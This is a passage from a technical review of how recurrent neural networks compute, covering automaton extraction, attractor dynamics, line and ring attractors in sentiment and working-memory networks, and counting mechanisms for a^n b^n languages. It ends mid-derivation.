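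The states of such a machine can be regions of state space rather than fixed points. In the parity task, for example, the network reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. If it reads an endless string of 1s, it has to keep alternating between "odd" and "even", so it never settles. Its two machine states are regions, and a 1 maps each region into the other. A flip-flop's states are fixed points because the network receives no input between pulses and can settle.

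van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed how these regions form during training. They trained a 100-unit network on all parity strings of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. To do so, they treated the hidden state after each string as one state of the automaton, and merged two of them if the network had brought them to the same place. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for every history. Around the time the training error reached zero, branches began to merge, until the automaton was finite. At that point the network started to solve strings of every length they tried, up to 10,000.

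Their explanation relies on continuity, meaning that nearby hidden states give similar outputs. If two histories require the same future outputs and the network already handles one correctly, moving the other's hidden state towards that one's reduces the error. In their theory, two states can merge only if they require the same output after every possible continuation in the training data, and all 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. Merging also requires enough data, small initial weights and long enough histories. Short histories can therefore keep separate states, which leaves the automaton correct but larger than necessary.

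### Extracting automata from gated networks

Early extraction methods scaled badly. One divides every hidden dimension into intervals, which gives $2^{50}$ cells for 50 units with only two intervals each. Clustering avoids the grid, but the analyst has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, and the network's classification of the string gives the answer. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails. Nobody can answer this second question exactly for an RNN, so the paper approximates the answer.

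1. Treat all hidden states as a single cell, and build a rough second automaton whose states are the cells.
2. Compare it with the automaton that L* proposes, and look for a string on which the two disagree.
3. Run the network on that string. If the L* automaton is wrong, return the string to L* as a counterexample.
4. If the rough automaton is wrong, split one of its cells in two and compare again.

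The search never produces a false counterexample, and every state in the L* automaton reflects a real difference in how the network treats some strings. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either one matches the network.

The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each GRU trained on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random regular languages and, with a 30-second limit, recovered the exact target for 36 of them.

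They then tried balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton can recognise at unlimited depth because it requires counting. The automata they extracted were correct up to a nesting depth of eight, and each counterexample added one level. For the GRU, the search also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

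An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses did worse. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet the search quickly found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". After about three minutes L* had produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, so in a case like this the counterexamples are more useful than the automaton. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

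These automata show which strings a network accepts, but much less about how it does so. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its evidence, so it merges any internal states that lead to the same future answers. Two attractors can therefore become a single state in the extracted automaton.

### From hidden states to programs

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated a further step, turning the machine into Python code, in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS, trains the smallest RNN it can find that solves a task. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to simplify the weights without altering the outputs. Next, it groups the hidden states into clusters, labels each cluster with bits or integers, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the transitions.

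On binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which encode two bits. One is the output bit and the other is the carry. If $b$ is the old carry and $c$ and $d$ are the incoming digits, the extracted rules are

$$\text{output} = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad \text{new carry} = 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of its arguments are 1. This is the ordinary method of adding column by column. Michaud and colleagues then used a program verifier to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers far longer than those in the training data.

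MIPS produced fully correct code for 32 of 62 small tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model given ten-element example lists and three attempts, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and 19 went unsolved. Language models have improved a great deal since early 2024, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

The 30 failures tell us more about extraction. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task on which training didn't reach 100% accuracy, so in each of these cases a network could do the task and MIPS couldn't turn it into correct code. MIPS succeeded on parity and on addition modulo 3, but not on addition modulo 4 to 8 or on balanced parentheses. They identify two main causes:

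- Noise and nonlinearity can blur the clusters, so that a few entries in the table of transitions are wrong and no simple formula fits.
- Some networks compute with continuous quantities. This is why MIPS failed when the task was to report the most frequent digit so far.

In the journal version, Michaud and colleagues present MIPS as a proof of concept, with the long-term aim of producing programs that people can formally verify. Later work has mostly extended extraction to new kinds of machine. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, handle very large or even infinite alphabets, which matters for real-world inputs. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* returns to clustering and builds machines that output a string instead of accepting or rejecting one. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep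 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies extraction to networks that choose actions with incomplete information. It fits a small controller to a network's decisions on sampled runs so that existing verification tools can check the controller.

### Hopping between attractors in a working-memory task

In a flip-flop, each new pulse overwrites an old bit, but a network that compares two inputs must respond to the second in a way that depends on the first. Chotibut, Evnin and Horinouchi (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory of Sparse Neuronal Networks with Heterogeneous Timescales*, describe networks that do this by moving between attractors. The networks, taken from an earlier study published in *PNAS* in 2025, have 200 units, 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory. They receive a cue of +1 or −1 for 250 milliseconds, then a second cue after a 250-millisecond delay, and output whether the two match.

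The first cue sends the state to one of two attractors, where it remains during the delay. The second cue then sends it to one of four attractors, one for each ordered pair of cues. A linear readout separates the two "match" attractors from the two "non-match" ones. The task needs only two final states, so the network retains more information than its answer requires.

Chotibut and colleagues argue that the attractors must be only weakly stable, because each cue has to push the state out of its current basin (the set of states that flow to an attractor). The *PNAS* study found that this weak stability emerges without fine tuning when the networks train with noise and can learn how quickly each unit responds. Moderate noise improved performance, made the inhibitory units roughly ten times slower than the excitatory ones, and moved the eigenvalues at the delay attractors closer to the edge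 of stability.

Weak stability makes switching easier, but the argument that switching requires it seems too strong. Eigenvalues describe the dynamics close to an attractor, while switching depends on the distance to the edge of the basin and the strength of the input. The single unit at the start of this account has a slope of 0.17, which is far from marginal, and a pulse of 2 still flips it. Chotibut and colleagues contribute a theory that predicts how close the eigenvalues come to the stability boundary, given the statistics of the weights and response times, but it doesn't calculate the size of the basins.

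### Networks that imitate hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few discrete states, with fixed probabilities, and emits symbols with different probabilities in each state. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) found that RNNs imitate one by a different mechanism from the obvious one, which would be to have an attractor for each state and let noise move the network between them.

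They gave plain RNNs random numbers as input at every step and trained them to match the statistics of the model's output sequences. They mostly analyzed networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs. The simplest target has two states and switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step. One state nearly always emits the first of three symbols, and the other nearly always emits the third.

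Without noise, every trained network settled to the same single fixed point from wherever it started. With noise, its state travelled around a closed loop, and stronger noise made the loop larger. On the loop, Torre and colleagues distinguish three kinds of region by how long the network takes to change its most likely symbol:

| Region | Steps until the symbol changes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
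| Cluster | more than 8 | Locally stable, and noise determines when the state leaves |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | A few unstable directions push the state away from the cluster |
| Transition | fewer than 2 | Fast, nearly deterministic movement to the next cluster |

In the two-state case, Torre and colleagues traced the switch to two groups of three units, which they call kick neurons. Each group is silent while the network's state is in a cluster and becomes active as the state leaves in one particular direction. Two larger populations, about 70 units in all, accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons or removed the noise input to the larger populations, the state stayed trapped in its cluster. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the next cluster. Interventions on other units left the switching intact. These experiments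 give stronger evidence than the fixed points could, because a standard fixed-point search at zero input would have found one attractor and no sign of two states.

The slow regions also don't correspond one-to-one to the states of the target model. When Torre and colleagues trained networks on chains of three, four or five states, the loop didn't gain any slow regions. The networks reproduced the intermediate states through the angle between the loop and the output weights. When the target model had more connections between its states, the networks formed several loops, each joining a pair of slow regions.

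It is less certain how closely these networks imitate a Markov model. A Markov model's chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long it has been there, so in the two-state example its stays vary widely around an average of 20 steps. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, which suggests more regular stays. Three of their four measures (how often each symbol occurs, how often the symbol changes, and which symbol follows which) wouldn't detect this difference, but the fourth, which compares whole sequences, might.

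### When attractors do not make a discrete machine

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that every RNN on a computer is in one sense a finite-state machine, because its numbers have finite precision. But 200 units with 32 bits each allow up to $2^{6400}$ states. A machine that large explains nothing, so it is more useful to ask whether a small machine gives the same behaviour.

A network with a few attractors acts as a small state machine only if an input has the same effect wherever the state is around a given attractor. The single unit can fail this condition. From the lower state, a pulse of 1 moves it to −0.72, and it falls back without further input. Three such pulses in a row take it to −0.72, −0.42 and then 0.16, from where it rises to the upper state. The same three pulses spaced ten steps apart never flip it. Because the effect of a pulse depends on how recently the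 others came, a two-state machine can't describe the unit's response, even though its fixed points are two attractors and a boundary between them. A two-state machine would describe it if the pulses were larger or the unit had enough time to settle between them.

Continuous attractors fail for a different reason. The moving-average network in Sussillo and Barak's study stores two continuous values on a sheet of slow points, and the analyst must choose how to divide that sheet into cells. A finer division gives a more accurate machine with more states, and no number of states is the right one. The machine is also accurate only for a limited time, because the network's state drifts slowly and will eventually cross into another cell without any input.

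The difference between a network and the discrete machine extracted from it matters most when someone wants a guarantee. The proofs in *Differentiable Exact Learning* apply to the discrete controllers it extracts, and carry over to the original networks only under additional conditions. Michaud and colleagues' proof for binary addition also applies to the Python program extracted from an RNN. The RNN itself could still make an error on a long enough input if small deviations built up until a hidden state crossed into the wrong cluster.

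## How does a network add up evidence and hold a continuous value?

A network that stores a running total has to leave its state wherever the inputs have put it, because the total can take any value. A flip-flop instead pulls its state back to one of a few stored values, so small errors disappear. The linear unit $h \to \lambda h + x$ stores a running total perfectly when $\lambda = 1$.

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the total leaks away, with a time constant of about 100 steps for $\lambda = 0.99$ and about 1,000 for $\lambda = 0.999$. If the unit receives an input of 1 at each of 200 steps, the correct total is 200, but the unit reaches 181 with $\lambda = 0.999$, 87 with $\lambda = 0.99$, and 632 with $\lambda = 1.01$. A leaky unit also gives recent inputs more weight than early ones, and a unit with $\lambda$ above 1 does the reverse.

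Training also depends on $\lambda$. An input's effect on the state $k$ steps later is proportional to $\lambda^k$, and so is the gradient (the derivative of the error that training follows) when it passes back through $k$ steps. A continuous attractor preserves both the stored value and the gradient. In a network with separate attractors, the memory can last while the gradient vanishes, as Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) point out in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*. In the one-unit flip-flop with a recurrent weight of 1.5, the slope at each attractor is 0.39, so the effect of a small change shrinks to less than 0.0001 of its size in ten steps, even though the bit itself lasts forever. Such a network can remember across a long gap, but gradients give it very little help in learning what to remember.

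### A line attractor in many dimensions

Near a fixed point, a trained network follows the linear system

$$\delta_t = J\,\delta_{t-1} + B\,x_t$$

where $\delta$ is the displacement from the fixed point, $J$ is the Jacobian, and $B$ is the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to the input. After $k$ further steps, an input $x$ has contributed

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\,(\ell_a^\top B x)$$

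to the state. Here $r_a$ and $\ell_a$ are the right and left eigenvectors of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_a$, scaled so that $\ell_a^\top r_a = 1$. If $\lambda_1$ is close to 1 and the other eigenvalues are much smaller, only the term $r_1(\ell_1^\top B x)$ remains after a few steps. The right eigenvector $r_1$ points along the line of stored values, and the number $\ell_1^\top B x$ is the amount that the input adds to the total.

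Take a network of two units with the update

$$(a, b) \to (a - 0.5b,\; 0.5b)$$

Every state with $b = 0$ is a fixed point, so the line runs along $r_1 = (1, 0)$. The left eigenvector is $\ell_1 = (1, -1)$. A push of $(0.5, -0.5)$ from the origin immediately moves $a$ to 0.5, and $a$ then rises to 0.75, 0.875 and on toward 1. A push of $(0.5, 0.5)$ also moves $a$ to 0.5, but $a$ then falls to 0.25, 0.125 and on toward 0. Both pushes initially move the state the same distance along the line, but only the first has a lasting effect.

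### Choosing which evidence to count

*Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* (2017) describes an experiment by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) in which monkeys watched randomly moving coloured dots. Depending on the context, they had to report either the dominant colour or the dominant direction of motion, so the same dots could require different responses. Because the dots were noisy, the monkeys had to accumulate evidence over time.

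Mante and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on the task, with two sensory inputs and two context inputs. Its output had to match the sign of the relevant sensory input. In each context they found a line of slow points along which the network accumulated the evidence. In the motion context, the left eigenvector for the slow direction, which they called the selection vector, was nearly perpendicular to the direction in which colour inputs pushed the state. In the colour context, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction in which motion inputs pushed the state. The irrelevant evidence moved the network's state, but the recurrent dynamics then cancelled the movement.

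We can reproduce this with the two-unit network by reversing the sign of one connection, which makes the update $(a, b) \to (a + 0.5b,\; 0.5b)$. The line stays in place, but the selection vector changes from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The push of $(0.5, 0.5)$ now moves the state 1 unit along the line, and the effect of the push of $(0.5, -0.5)$ decays to zero. A nonlinear network can make this switch without changing its weights, because the context input moves the state to a region where the units have different slopes, which changes the Jacobian.

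A network could also ignore colour by weakening the colour input before it arrives. In the product $\ell_1^\top B x$, this changes $B$ but not $\ell_1$. Anyone with the network's equations can compute both factors and see which one changes with context, but this is much harder to do for a brain. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) cites an argument that existing neural recordings can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

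In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to responses in monkeys' prefrontal cortex. A model with different recurrent dynamics in each context performed as well as one in which the context subtly changed the inputs. The evidence for the selection vector explanation is therefore much stronger in the artificial network than in the monkeys.

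### Counting positive and negative words

A sentiment classifier reads a review word by word and judges at the end whether it is positive or negative. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of network (plain RNNs, GRUs, LSTMs and a simpler gated design) on three datasets. Their main example is an LSTM trained on the largest dataset, 500,000 Yelp reviews.

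Before training, the LSTM's states spread over many dimensions. After training, two or three principal components (the directions in which the states vary most) captured about 90% of the variance. When the researchers removed the input, the state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. They found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve aligned with the readout weights. They counted a state as an approximate fixed point if its units typically changed by no more than 0.0001 per step. Even a steady drift at that rate would change a unit by less than 0.02 over an average review of 175 words.

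The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, so the first word of an average review still had about 84% of its effect at the end. The next two modes had time constants of around 100 words, so about 17% of the effect remained. All the other modes decayed faster.

The left eigenvector of the slowest mode, $\ell_1$, determines which inputs the network adds up. All along the curve, $\ell_1^\top B x$ had one sign for positive words such as "amazing", the opposite sign for negative words such as "horrible", and a value near zero for neutral words. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve, so each positive or negative word moved the state to a neighbouring fixed point, where it stayed until the next informative word.

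The network reads a word of the review at every step, so it isn't obvious that fixed points with zero input should matter. Repeating the linearization with the average word vector as input gave the same results, but that vector was almost zero, so this is a weak check. Neutral words provide better support because they barely move the state, so a run of them leaves the network close to its zero-input dynamics.

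Adding up evidence along the line accounts for most of the networks' accuracy. A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a fixed weight, adds up the weights and ignores word order. It classified 93.4% of the Yelp test reviews correctly, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. On IMDB film reviews, it beat all four networks. Adding up words can't explain the networks' advantage of about two percentage points on Yelp.

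The linear description also can't replace the network. Its prediction of the next state was off by about 10%, and these errors accumulated over a whole review, making classification much worse. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM's accuracy, so the problem is the approximation's errors, not linearity itself. The mechanism was similar in nearly all the networks, though a plain RNN trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

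### How "not" changes the next word

The remaining accuracy comes mainly from word order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of each test review, and accuracy fell by about 4%, to near the bag-of-words level.

To find the mechanism, they first invented a small language with known rules. Its ordinary words were worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. An intensifier doubled the value of the next word, and a negator reversed the sign of the next four. A GRU trained to report the running total stored it on a line attractor. The intensifier pushed the state off the line for one step, and the negator for four.

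Being off the line matters because the gates of a GRU depend on the hidden state. The input Jacobian $B$ is therefore different there, and the same word has a different effect. If $h_{\text{mod}}$ is the state just after a modifier and $w$ is the vector of readout weights, then the effect of the next word $x$ on the output is approximately

$$w^\top B(h_{\text{mod}})\,x$$

To find which words act as modifiers in a GRU trained on real Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $B$. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two" and "poisoning". Some of the odder words make sense in reviews, such as "zero" and "five", which change the meaning of "stars".

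After "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 words. Modifiers displaced the state almost entirely within a plane (96% of the variance), where the displacements decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words in the two directions. This plane lies outside the two largest principal components of the network's activity, so the usual plot of the line attractor doesn't show it. Directions that account for very little of the variance can still affect whether the network classifies "not bad" as praise.

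Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested the plane's role by removing the state's component in it at every step. As they expected, this disrupted the effect of modifiers but left the adding up of positive and negative words intact. The network's trained starting state also lay off the line, in a position that amplified the first words of a review. When they removed the starting state's component in the plane, the network misclassified 68 more test reviews, a 0.17% drop in accuracy, while removing its component in a random plane made no difference. Words at the end also counted for more, because the output's initial response to a word took about 50 steps to fall to its lasting value. When they added 50 blank tokens to each review to let this response decay, the network misclassified 20 more test reviews.

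They then added these effects to a bag-of-words classifier, giving it modifiers whose influence fades over the following words and extra weights for the beginning and end of a review. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because the simpler model has to do the task itself. On Yelp, the classifier's accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. On IMDB, it rose from 89.47% to 90.75%, closing about 60% of the gap to the best network, an LSTM with 91.59%.

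### More than two classes

With two classes, one number can record the balance of evidence. With $N$ classes, a classifier typically computes $N$ scores and turns them into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only $N - 1$ numbers matter. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) cites earlier work on text classification in which the attractors formed an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner represents strong evidence for one class, and the centre represents no preference.

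The result assumes that each text belongs to exactly one class and that evidence for one class provides little information about the others. Star ratings violate the second assumption because evidence for five stars is also evidence against one star, so a network could track much of the evidence along a single line. If several labels can apply to the same text, the network may need a separate total for each label.

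Even with suitable classes, a network may use fewer than $N - 1$ dimensions. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained networks to recognise which of seven kinds of request a user was making to a voice assistant, in a dataset with nearly equal numbers of each. They expected six dimensions, but in networks with 20 hidden units they found four for the GRU and plain RNN and five for the LSTM. The number also changed with the sizes of the network's layers.

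These numbers depend on how one counts dimensions. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues counted the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance of the hidden states. This method can miss a direction that has little variance but still matters, like the modifier plane in the sentiment network. The lower numbers are still plausible, because if seven readout vectors point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, a state in that plane can select any of the seven classes. A network needs the full $N - 1$ dimensions only if it keeps track of the evidence for every class, and a short request may not require that.

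The number of outputs can also far exceed the number of dimensions. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, gave networks noisy measurements of a hidden point in a plane and trained them to report which side of each of several lines the point lay on. Six lines can divide a plane into 22 regions, but the trained RNNs stored an estimate of the point itself, on a two-dimensional continuous attractor.

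Vafidis and colleagues proved that an optimal network must encode such an estimate under three conditions:

- There are at least as many lines as dimensions.
- The directions perpendicular to the lines span the space.
- The measurements contain noise.

With noise, the probability that the point lies on one side of a line depends on its estimated distance from that line, and the distances from enough lines determine its position. An optimal network could be certain of each answer if there were no noise, and its outputs would then contain no information about distance. The theorem covers what the state must encode at each moment, but not whether the state must stay still when the input stops, so the evidence for an attractor comes from the trained networks.

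### Are these true continuous attractors?

Strictly speaking, a continuous attractor consists entirely of fixed points. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, show how fragile this is with two units that inhibit each other:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + [1 - w x_2]_+, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + [1 - w x_1]_+$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero, and $w$ is the strength of the inhibition. At $w = 1$, every state with nonnegative values and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ is a fixed point. The eigenvalue is 0 along this line and −2 across it, so nearby states move quickly onto the line and then stop.

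If $w$ changes to 0.99, the eigenvalue along the line becomes −0.01, and the only remaining fixed point has both units at about 0.5025. If $w$ changes to 1.01, the eigenvalue becomes 0.01 and the fixed point where both units are equal becomes a saddle. States then drift towards the attractors at $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. The line is structurally unstable, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the equations alter its qualitative behaviour. Training changes the weights at every update, and synapses in a brain also fluctuate, so neither a trained network nor a brain is likely to keep a perfect line.

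A ring attractor breaks in the same way. Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a six-unit ring network designed to model how fruit flies track their heading. The ring of fixed points broke into 2 to 12 separate fixed points.

One solution is to fix $\lambda = 1$ in the architecture. Park and colleagues note that each unit of the original LSTM, which had no forget gate, contains a line attractor that no trainable parameter can destroy. Adding a trainable forget gate makes a leak possible again. They propose instead storing values in the timing of stable oscillations, or limit cycles, which survive small changes to the weights.

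### Why an approximate attractor can be enough

A small error in $w$ changes the two-unit network's fixed points but has little effect on its memory over short times. Suppose the network stores the state $(0.7, 0.3)$, a difference of 0.4. After 5 units of time, the difference shrinks to 0.38 at $w = 0.99$ and grows to 0.42 at $w = 1.01$. States still approach the line about 200 times faster than they drift along it. The two versions are therefore almost interchangeable for a task that requires a memory lasting 5 units, although the network with $w = 0.99$ eventually loses the stored difference and the one with $w = 1.01$ eventually turns every value into one of two extremes.

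Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem of Fenichel's. The theorem applies when the continuous attractor is bounded, the equations are smooth enough, and nearby states approach the attractor at a rate that stays well above zero. A small enough change to the dynamics then leaves an attracting surface of the same shape close to the original. This surface is invariant, meaning that states on it stay there (except possibly at an edge), and they move along it slowly. Ságodi and colleagues call it a slow manifold.

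If $v$ is the highest speed on the slow manifold, a stored value moves an average distance of at most $vt$ in time $t$. Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse, that under similar conditions, adding a correction no larger than $v$ to the dynamics turns the slow manifold into a true continuous attractor. The speed $v$ is therefore a more useful measure of how far a network is from a continuous attractor than the number of fixed points.

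By the theorem, a ring either has equal numbers of attractors and saddles alternating around it, or becomes a limit cycle, which the state travels around slowly forever. With eight evenly spaced attractors and saddles midway between them, a stored angle drifts by at most 22.5 degrees. With one attractor, every angle except the saddle's eventually drifts to that attractor. On a limit cycle, the error can grow to 180 degrees.

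Ságodi and colleagues trained plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs of 64, 128 and 256 units either to remember the direction of a target or to track a heading by adding up angular velocities. The trained networks had slow rings, most often with alternating attractors and saddles, and less often with limit cycles.

Training trials on the heading task lasted 256 steps. Over that period, the highest speed on the ring limited the error, as the theory predicts. After much longer times, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Two networks could perform equally well at the trained length and very differently on longer delays, so we can't tell from accuracy on the task which kind of ring a network has.

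The way they located these rings makes the result somewhat less surprising. They selected states whose outputs were closest to points on the target circle and fitted a closed curve through them, which will tend to produce a ring. They also excluded networks with a normalised error above 1% from the analysis of memory errors, and added noise to the hidden state during training, which favours attracting solutions. The eigenvalues are a more independent source of evidence. In the example networks, the largest eigenvalue stayed near zero around the ring and was clearly separated from the next.

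Architecture can bring a network closer to the ideal. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports that networks with divisive normalization, in which pooled activity scales down each unit's response, learned slow manifolds made up mostly of marginally stable fixed points. The highest speeds were around $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$. By the bound above, a speed of $10^{-4}$ allows an average error of at most 0.01 over 100 units of time. But a numerical search identifies marginal stability only to within some tolerance, so this is evidence of a very good approximation, not a perfect continuum.

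### Two well-known attractors under closer examination

Marraffa and colleagues' reduced models use one or two variables to describe the slow motion of a large network. They applied these models to the context-dependent task of Mante and colleagues. With the sensory inputs off, the 100-unit network had a stable fixed point with one slow direction. On their account, what looks like a line of stored totals is a curve along which states slowly return to this point.

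A constant sensory input changes the dynamics on the curve so that it contains two attractors, one for each choice, with an unstable fixed point between them. The input's strength and sign determine where the unstable point lies, and hence which attractor the network reaches from its usual starting states. For one weak input, the direct push along the curve was towards the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly.

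Marraffa and colleagues conclude that the input's direction doesn't determine the decision by itself, which is convincing for constant inputs. But the original task has noisy evidence, which they treat as a small disturbance around a constant mean, whereas the selection vector was meant to explain how a network accumulates each fluctuation. A curve with two attractors would not weight fluctuations equally, because evidence that arrives after the state is well past the unstable point is less likely to change the outcome. The two accounts may be closest for small displacements and short times, where the slow direction approximately integrates the input.

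Marraffa and colleagues also analysed a network that Driscoll and colleagues had trained on a collection of short tasks. Driscoll and colleagues found that the network used the same ring attractor for tasks that required it to remember a direction. In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a cue for the task, then a stimulus at some angle. The stimulus disappears for a memory period, and when a fixation signal turns off, the network has to respond in the direction of the stimulus. Driscoll and colleagues interpreted the position on the ring during the memory period as the stored angle.

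*JEDI* reports a similar result from a model fitted to the activity of a multitask network. The state moved from a single central fixed point during the cue period to one of several others arranged roughly in a ring, each corresponding to a different target direction.

Marraffa and colleagues reduced the 256-unit network to two variables, with the inputs set as they are during the memory period. They found a repelling fixed point inside the ring, and one attractor and one saddle on the ring. Two heteroclinic trajectories (trajectories that join two different fixed points) run from the saddle to the attractor, one around each side, completing the ring. If the memory period never ended, the network would end up at the same angle after nearly every stimulus. The ring works as a memory only because the network responds before the state has moved far.

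This is a slow manifold of the kind Ságodi and colleagues describe, with the fewest fixed points possible. Since such a ring survives small changes to the weights, Marraffa and colleagues suggest that it is the common mechanism of networks trained on short-term memory. The slow ring may well be common, but Ságodi and colleagues found that the number of fixed points on it differs between networks.

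The number of attractors that Marraffa and colleagues report for Driscoll's network also depends on their fit. They modeled the motion on the two-dimensional surface with a pair of cubic polynomials, and such a model can have at most nine isolated fixed points. A ring with $n$ attractors also has $n$ saddles and at least one fixed point inside it, so a cubic model can't have more than four attractors on the ring. The fit would miss finer structure, such as a separate attractor for each of eight target directions. Running the full network through much longer memory periods would show whether there is more than one attractor, since the stored angles would collect at one value if there is a single attractor and at several if there are more.

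## How do recurrent networks count?

To recognise strings of the form $a^n b^n$ ($n$ copies of a followed by $n$ copies of b), a network has to count the a's and compare that count with the number of b's. It could store the count as a continuous value, like a total on a line attractor, but then a small error can make it accept a string such as $a^{100}b^{101}$, which has only one b too many. As with balanced parentheses, no finite automaton can recognise this language if $n$ is unlimited.

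Most early experiments used a prediction version of the task. The network reads one string after another and predicts the next symbol. It can't predict when the first b will come, but once it has read that b, it should predict b until it has read the last one, then predict the a that begins the next string.

### Two ways to keep a count

One mechanism stores the count as a distance from a fixed point. Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, illustrate it with a single number $x$ that starts at 0:

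$$\text{a: } x \to \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{b: } x \to 2x - 1$$

Both updates leave $x = 1$ unchanged. Each a halves the state's distance from 1, and each b doubles it. For the string aaabbb, the state starts at 0 and goes through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Five a's shrink the distance to 1/32, and five b's restore it, so the string is complete when the state returns to 0.

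The other mechanism is a memory cell that adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The string is complete when the cell returns to 0.

The halving counter uses up one binary digit of precision for every symbol. Suppose the fixed point is at 0.5 and the state starts at 1, a distance of 0.5 away. Double-precision numbers just above 0.5 are $2^{-53}$ apart, so the state still differs from the fixed point after 52 a's, but the next one rounds it to exactly 0.5. After that, no number of b's can bring it back. With 32-bit numbers, the limit is 23 a's. (A fixed point at exactly 0 would allow over a thousand halvings in double precision, because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0.)

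An additive counter needs only enough digits to write down the count, so in double precision it can count to $2^{53}$, about 9 quadrillion. But its state has to grow without bound, and a tanh unit's state stays between -1 and 1. Making the steps smaller helps only to a limited extent. A unit with the update $h \to \tanh(h + 0.001)$ stalls near 0.144 however many a's it reads, because there tanh shrinks the state by as much as the input adds.

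Noise also affects the halving counter much more than the additive one, because every b doubles any existing error. If the state starts 0.5 from the fixed point, an error of 0.001 after the last a is enough to confuse neighbouring counts once there are eight or nine a's. An additive counter with steps of 1 and independent errors of 0.001 at each step would typically take about 250,000 steps to drift by half a count. Wiles, Blair and Bodén cite proofs in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that a noisy recurrent network can't robustly process any language that finite automata can't recognise. In practice, they expect performance to degrade gradually, with errors more likely on longer strings.

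### Contraction and expansion in trained networks

In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 networks with two hidden units each on strings up to $n = 11$. Both units oscillated in the network they analysed, although they had expected to find a unit whose activity rose steadily with the number of a's. One unit's oscillation shrank during the a's, and the other's grew during the b's. They compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

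Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman explained this mechanism with fixed points and eigenvalues in a 1999 paper. An earlier technical report by Rodriguez, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), describes a network trained up to $n = 11$ that predicted correctly up to $n = 16$. With the input held at a, the network had an attractor near $(0, 0.85)$, where the largest eigenvalue was −0.71. With the input held at b, it had a saddle near $(0.4, 0.8)$, with an unstable eigenvalue of −1.46. Because these eigenvalues are negative, the state jumps to the other side of the fixed point at every step, which produces the oscillation.

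Two conditions make this work for long strings. We can derive both from the linearized dynamics. After $n$ a's and $k$ b's, the state's displacement from the saddle along the unstable direction is approximately

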